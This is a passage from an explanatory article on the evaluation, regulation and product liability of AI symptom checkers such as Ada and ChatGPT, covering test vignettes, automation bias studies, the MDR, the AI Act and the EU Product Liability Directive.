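Marvin Kopka, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, found the same fault in ChatGPT. He gave several versions the same cases more than once, including 13 in which self-care was enough. The versions didn't all answer any of those 13 correctly on every run, according to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*. This measure is harsh, because one bad version can bring the score down to zero. But only a few versions, such as o3 and GPT-5, ever recommended self-care. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may do better, although Kopka warned that newer models "do not automatically provide better answers". Babylon's exam claim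 had the same weakness, since a high score on medical questions doesn't show that software can tell who needs a doctor.

Repeating the test cases matters because a language model can give the same person different advice on two occasions, and a single test shows a regulator only one of the possible answers.

Kopka's team in Berlin has also tried to improve the test cases. Many studies reuse or imitate a set of 45 cases that clinicians compiled in 2015, partly from textbooks, according to *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*. Bionity's *Dr. KI under the magnifying glass* reports that Kopka's team works from real patient cases instead. Old published cases have another drawback for testing chatbots, because the chatbots' training data may include both the cases and their answers.

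Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups of users. Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, entered each of four cases into Ada, Isabel and Docus AI twice, once for a man and once for a woman, both in their forties. In a heart-attack case without chest pressure, Ada ranked heart attack third for the man, at 6%, and fifth for the woman, at 3%. In a case of a blood clot in the lung, it ranked the clot first for the man and third for the woman, behind heart attack. The other two programs' results also differed by sex, sometimes to the woman's advantage.

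These differences aren't necessarily errors. Heart attacks are more common in men of that age, so a program that starts from how common a disease is should give the woman a lower figure. Four invented patients can't show whether that figure matches how often women with those symptoms have the disease. Khan and Paasche-Orlow also ran each case only once, always with the man first. In the heart-attack case without chest pressure, Ada's first suggestion had the same urgency label for the man and the woman, so the lower ranking may not have changed what the woman would do. But a real difference between the sexes in missed heart attacks would be serious, and only results broken down by sex could reveal it.

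### The figures a regulator should demand

An invented example shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Suppose that 1,000 people use an app and 50 of them need emergency care. The app catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly sends 10% of the other 950 to the emergency department:

| | Sent to emergency care | Not sent |
|---|---|---|
| Need emergency care (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Don't need it (950) | 95 | 855 |

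Among 1,000 people, 50 of whom have an emergency, the app misses ten emergencies and sends 95 people to emergency care needlessly. Its advice is right for the other 895, or 89.5%. An app that never sent anyone to emergency care would be right for 950, or 95%, but would miss all 50 emergencies.

A regulator should insist on two separate figures, the share of emergencies the app misses and the share of users without an emergency whom it sends to emergency care. Both should come from people who entered their own symptoms, without help, into the version on sale, and the manufacturer should break them down by sex and age. The manufacturer should also report how many users got no answer and, for each probability the app gave a condition, how often users turned out to have that condition. If the app uses a language model, the manufacturer should also report how often the advice changes when the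 same person asks again.

This is expensive. To measure the 80% in the example to within five percentage points either way, a study needs about 250 emergencies. If 5% of users have emergencies, it needs 5,000 users, and someone has to find out afterwards what was wrong with each of them. This is one reason to test in emergency departments, where emergencies are much more common (27% of the patients in Erlangen). That's a reasonable start, but it can't show how well the app handles the milder and vaguer complaints people have at home.

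Vignettes are still useful for checking updates and for testing how an app handles rare, dangerous conditions that even a sample of 5,000 users might not include. But they shouldn't be the main evidence that an app is safe for the public.

The manufacturer should also show what users would have decided without the app, because many people at home are choosing between the app and their own judgement. An app can be much worse than a doctor at triage and still be worth having, but it's hard to see the benefit of one that is no better than its users. Knitza and colleagues cite research by Schmieding and others in which none of 22 symptom checkers did better than lay people at deciding whether a case needed emergency care or self-care.

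Ada advertises its product as "the most accurate symptom checker app". Even if that is true, it says only that the others are worse.

### Why harm seldom reaches the manufacturer

Follow-up after sale is supposed to catch problems that earlier studies missed. Under the MDR, a manufacturer must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously deteriorated. The duty includes indirect harm, so it can apply when wrong advice to stay at home delays treatment.

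But the manufacturer has to learn of the incident first. Suppose an app tells a woman with a clot in her lung to rest, and she collapses two days later. The hospital treats the clot and records it, but the staff have little reason to ask whether she used an app, and she may not connect the advice with her collapse. If she dies, her family may never know that she used one. The manufacturer sees only a completed assessment that looks like thousands of others. Needless visits are even less likely to come to light, because a patient sent home with good news has little reason to complain.

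Even when someone complains, it is hard to tell whether the app failed. The MDR's definition of an incident centres on malfunctions, worsening performance and inadequate information from the manufacturer. An app that catches 80% of emergencies can miss one while working as designed, so the manufacturer can argue that a particular miss was within the expected error rate.

These reporting duties don't apply to general chatbots, whose makers state no medical purpose, and cases come to light as anecdotes. Science Media Center's *Chatbots als Erstkontakt bei medizinischen Fragen* (2026) mentions a man who went to the emergency department late because of what ChatGPT had told him about stroke-like symptoms.

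A short list of reported incidents is weak evidence that a symptom checker is safe. The manufacturer has to actively look for harm, for instance by asking a random sample of users what happened a week after they used the app. Hospitals that build Ada into their own apps could go further and, with patients' consent, compare its advice with their doctors' eventual diagnoses. A notified body could press for both, since the MDR already requires manufacturers to actively collect data after sale.

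## What patients do with the advice, and who is liable when it is wrong

Ada Health's *Does Ada act as a medical device?* cautions users "not to base healthcare decisions" on what the app tells them, but also states that the app is a class IIa medical device. The app is in that class because people use it to make healthcare decisions, so Ada holds a certificate for a use it advises against.

Ada Health's marketing also contradicts the warning. Its *Care utilization* advertises that Ada reaches patients "before the decision", and in March 2026 the company announced that its assessment had "changed the behavior of 3 in 5 patients".

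Relying on an app can be sensible, as when someone goes to hospital because an app correctly flagged a possible heart attack. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice even when one's own knowledge or other evidence contradicts it, and it is visible only when the advice is wrong. Researchers who find that people follow an app's advice therefore can't distinguish good reliance from bad unless they also record whether the advice was right.

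### What patients did after using Ada

In the winter of 2017–18, Miller and colleagues asked 523 patients in a South London GP's waiting room to try Ada before their appointment. Of the 494 who answered, 86.0% said the app hadn't changed their decision about what to do next. Another 12.8% said they would have chosen something less urgent, such as a pharmacy or a later appointment, and 1.2% would have gone to the emergency department. Among those aged 18 to 24, 22% said Ada had changed a decision, while nobody over 70 did. But the patients were minutes from seeing a doctor, so they had little reason to change their plans, and nobody checked whether Ada's advice was right.

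A newer study, *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 1,470 adults who used Ada inside the app of the Portuguese hospital group CUF. The German research ministry funded the study, and ten of the 11 authors worked for Ada or CUF. Users stated their plans before the assessment and again after reading the result. The researchers then checked CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed users who had none.

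Of the 721 people whose actions could be established, about 59% ended up somewhere other than where they had planned. Three senior CUF doctors, who knew neither Ada's advice nor the patients' plans, judged what care each patient had needed. Among 382 patients who didn't go to the emergency department, 29.8% had planned the right level of care and 64.4% received it.

Most of that improvement came after people had read Ada's advice and stated their new plans. Among the 363 patients with ratings at both points, the share with a suitable plan rose only from 30.0% before the assessment to 35.3% straight after it. The app then showed them services they could book, such as a video consultation with a GP. Many people who had planned to see a specialist saw a GP instead, which the doctors often considered the better choice. Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the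 advice from that of the booking links. They also had no control group to account for people who would have changed their plans without the app, because their symptoms got better or worse or a specialist had no appointments. The study therefore can't support the phrase "changed the behavior".

The paper also reveals little about wrong advice. Ada gave the most suitable urgency advice in 77% of the 385 cases the doctors rated, and the paper doesn't report separately what patients did in the other 89. The doctors couldn't rate the 50 people who stayed at home, because there were no medical notes. Another 749 people neither visited CUF nor gave a usable answer to the email. Either group could easily include someone whom the app had wrongly reassured.

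The study does include two clear cases of the opposite error, in which patients who had planned to go to the emergency department went elsewhere although Ada had recommended emergency care. One had pneumonia and the other a suspected broken wrist.

### When the advice is wrong

Experiments with written cases can measure automation bias more directly, because the researchers know the right answer. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave 600 lay people in Germany one case each, drawn from 27 that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw a result from either Ada or ChatGPT and chose again. The shares of correct choices were:

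| Cases | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada helped mainly by persuading people that they could look after a minor complaint themselves. Chance could explain the seemingly large changes in emergency cases, because so few people had an emergency.

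Only 29 people in the Ada group started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. Eight of them (28%) abandoned their answer, but with so few people, the true share could be from about 15% to 46%. The result also combines advice that was too relaxed with advice that was too cautious, and only overly relaxed advice could lead someone having a heart attack to stay at home.

People also ignored good advice. Kopka and colleagues report that 170 people started with a wrong answer and received right advice from Ada, and that only 63 of them (37%) corrected themselves. The figure of 170 can't be right, because only about 141 people in the Ada group started with a wrong answer, so the true share is probably higher. The participants also saw a finished result about somebody else's symptoms. A person in pain who has just answered 30 questions about their own symptoms may trust the result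 more.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 participants read replies to medical questions, some by doctors and some by a language model. They rated the model's less accurate replies about as trustworthy as the doctors' and said they were likely to follow them. A reply counted as less accurate if most of the four doctors who checked it answered "maybe" or worse when asked whether it was accurate, so not all of these replies were dangerous. The participants only rated replies and had no decision of their own to make. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, however, cites experiments in which people said they would follow a chatbot less readily than a doctor.

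Talking to a chatbot adds another source of error. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,300 people in Britain were given medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than people without them. Users left out details and often didn't follow the models' correct suggestions. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of wrong advice, and the models date from 2024, but better models alone won't solve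 the problem if users don't give them the facts.

Ignoring good advice may well do more harm than following bad advice. In the earlier example, an app catches 40 of 50 emergencies. Miller and colleagues cite a survey of users of Isabel, another symptom checker, in which 14 of 26 people told to go to the emergency department said they went. At that rate, about 18 of the 40 would ignore a correct warning. If all ten people whom the app missed had been about to seek help, and 28% of them changed their minds as in the Ada experiment, about three would stay home. The figures come from tiny samples of different people, and some of the Isabel users may have been right not to go. Still, they show the trouble with Ada's caution, because a user who took it seriously would disregard the app's correct warnings along with its mistakes.

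### Who oversees the app at home

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The maker of a high-risk system must enable the people assigned to oversee it "to remain aware" of this tendency in themselves. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

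Neither article fits a patient using an app alone. No one has assigned the patient to oversee the system, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that puts Ada in its own app may be a deployer, but its staff can check Ada's advice only if they see it. In the CUF study, doctors received a patient's report only if the patient chose to share it, and a patient who has just been told they can stay at home has little reason to do so.

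Even where Article 14 does apply, Laux and Ruschemeier worry that makers will treat it as only a duty to display a notice. They argue that it should require measures that reduce the bias. Ada's caution is such a notice, and it probably doesn't reduce the bias because it gives users no way to recognise a wrong answer.

A more useful safeguard would be for the app to ask users what they planned to do, as CUF's version did, and never to discourage someone with chest pain from calling an ambulance unless a nurse or doctor had checked first. This would cost money and lead to more needless emergency visits, but it would address the most dangerous form of automation bias, in which patients follow the app's advice over their own correct judgement.

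### A missed heart attack and the manufacturer

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man in Germany feels tightness in his chest one evening and is about to call an ambulance, but he opens a symptom checker first. It lists a strained muscle as the first possible cause and advises him to rest at home. By morning he has had a heart attack that leaves him with lasting heart failure.

No court appears to have ruled on a symptom checker's triage error, so how judges would treat an injured patient's claim can only be inferred from legislation. The most important law is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must prove that the app was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect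 caused it.

The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or a remote server. This settles a long dispute under the 1985 directive it replaces. The manufacturer could still argue that bad advice is information, which the new directive doesn't cover, but that argument should fail for a symptom checker. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper that had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes. The court held that wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. But a newspaper only carries advice that somebody wrote, while the app calculates advice for a particular user, and that calculation makes it a product.

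**Was it defective?** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed heart attack doesn't prove a defect, since doctors miss some too. The man would have a strong case if the app never asked whether the pain spread to his arm, or if its maker knew of similar misses and did nothing. Under the directive, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and the recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A symptom checker is similar when it warns of emergencies, but no one can expect it to catch every one, so a court would probably still ask how often it misses heart attacks.

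The manufacturer has the test results, the complaints and the figures linking chest pain to heart attacks. If the man presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as the saved assessment and his hospital records, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the app was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply, or if the man shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. He could therefore win the case by proving a breach of the MDR, whether or not an authority has acted on it.

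To prove that the defect caused the harm, the man has to show that he would have called the ambulance without the app. The manufacturer can answer that most people in the Berlin experiment stuck to their own correct answer. A message to his wife saying "the app says it's a muscle" would be stronger evidence than any study, as would a record of what he had planned before the assessment.

He must also show that earlier treatment would have prevented his heart failure. Suppose 20 of every 100 people like him develop it when treated promptly, and 50 of every 100 when treated the next morning. Of those 50, 20 would have developed it anyway, and the delay harmed the other 30. The probability that the delay caused his heart failure is then 30/50, or 60%.

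In an English court, a patient only has to show that the wrong advice more likely than not caused his harm, so a 60% probability would be enough, but at 40% he would get nothing. The House of Lords took this approach in 1987, when it refused to compensate a boy for the 25% chance of recovery he had lost because a hospital missed his hip injury. German courts ordinarily require more than 60%, because the judge has to be convinced.

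The directive's presumptions could close that gap. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Heart damage is an expected result of a missed heart attack. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the man need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, for example by proving that it was already too late to save his heart when he opened the app.

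The manufacturer can't use the disclaimer to exclude liability to an injured person by contract. But a warning is part of how the manufacturer presents the product, so it can affect how much safety people may expect. A clear on-screen instruction to call an ambulance for chest pain would carry weight, but a general caution against using the app for health decisions should carry very little, because people open the app to make those decisions. The court can also reduce the man's compensation if he was partly at fault, and Ada's reminders to seek help sooner if symptoms get worse could matter here. If his pain became severe at midnight and he still waited until morning, he might lose part of his claim.

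People who use older apps are at a disadvantage, because versions on the market before the new directive's starting date stay under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable rules on disclosure and presumptions. Under the new directive, a substantial modification can make an old product count as a new one. Ada updates its app often, so lawyers will argue about which updates are substantial.

Great Britain isn't bound by the directive and keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which it is unclear whether software counts as a product. In the United States, that varies by state. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead for defects in the app, but not for the ideas expressed in it. An American maker of a symptom checker would surely try to argue that its advice counts as ideas.

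### The clinic, the insurer and the doctor

The man might have found the app through his clinic or health insurer. If that organisation had put its own name on the app and presented itself as the maker, the directive would treat it as a manufacturer, and he could bring the same claim against it. If the app still carried the real maker's name, the organisation would at most be a distributor, generally liable under the directive only if it failed to tell him within a month who had made or supplied the app.

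Otherwise the patient has to show under national law that the organisation was at fault. Offering a certified app is unlikely to be careless in itself, but it could be careless to keep offering it after reports of missed heart attacks, or to leave unread an assessment he shared that mentioned chest pain. He must also prove that the fault caused his injury, and he cannot rely on the directive's presumptions to do so.

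The Commission tried to make such claims easier with its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients now have considerably better legal tools against the company that made the app than against the clinic that chose it.

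The claim against a doctor who recommended the app is usually the hardest to win. The patient has to prove that a competent doctor wouldn't have recommended it. Suggesting a class IIa app to a healthy adult with minor complaints would probably be acceptable, but telling a patient with known heart disease to consult it before calling an ambulance would not. After a gross error in treatment, German law requires the doctor to prove that the error didn't cause the harm.

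Doctors can't easily know what the standard is, and Zawati and Lang centre their argument about professional responsibility on this problem. Doctors have to decide whether to recommend an app, which of thousands to choose, and what to do when a patient arrives with a list of possible diseases. In a survey of Australian GPs cited by Zawati and Lang, 60% gave not knowing which apps were effective as a reason for avoiding them. The Canadian Medical Association advises that apps may complement a doctor's care but never replace it, and it has no specific rules for symptom checkers. Zawati and Lang want the Canadian medical colleges, which license doctors, to issue guidance on how to recognise a safe app, when to recommend one and how to handle its results.

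They also doubt that disclaimers work. A court might decide that an app that links symptoms to diseases is making a diagnosis, even if it carries a disclaimer, and Canadian law allows only certain professions to diagnose. European device law already treats Ada's list as serving diagnosis.

Their broader claim is that such apps are "effectively unregulated in Canada and elsewhere". This was wrong about Ada in Europe when their article appeared in June 2024. A notified body had certified the version for hospitals and insurers 18 months earlier, and the consumer app, even as a class I device, already had to meet legal requirements on safety and evidence. The claim fits Canada better, since they report that symptom checkers are explicitly excluded from oversight there. It also fits general chatbots that fall outside device law.

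Their worry that neither doctors nor regulators will be able to explain an app's output also applies more to chatbots than to Ada. Ada's doctors can look up in their knowledge base why the app ranked a strained muscle above a heart attack. That would also help a court, because an expert could point to the figure that was wrong. With a language model, the expert might have to run the same conversation hundreds of times and count how often the advice was dangerous.

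Certification allows Ada to sell the app, but it doesn't settle their question about responsibility. It includes no guidance for GPs on when to recommend the app, and it doesn't protect the company from the man's claim. Under the new directive, a manufacturer can use compliance with a legal requirement as a defence only if that compliance made the product defective.

Product liability also applies to companies outside device law. The directive covers commercial software whether or not it is a medical device, and courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. If a general chatbot had told the man to rest, he could sue its maker too. He would find it harder to show that the chatbot had broken a safety rule, because fewer such rules apply to it, but its maker could hardly argue that questions about chest pain were unforeseeable.
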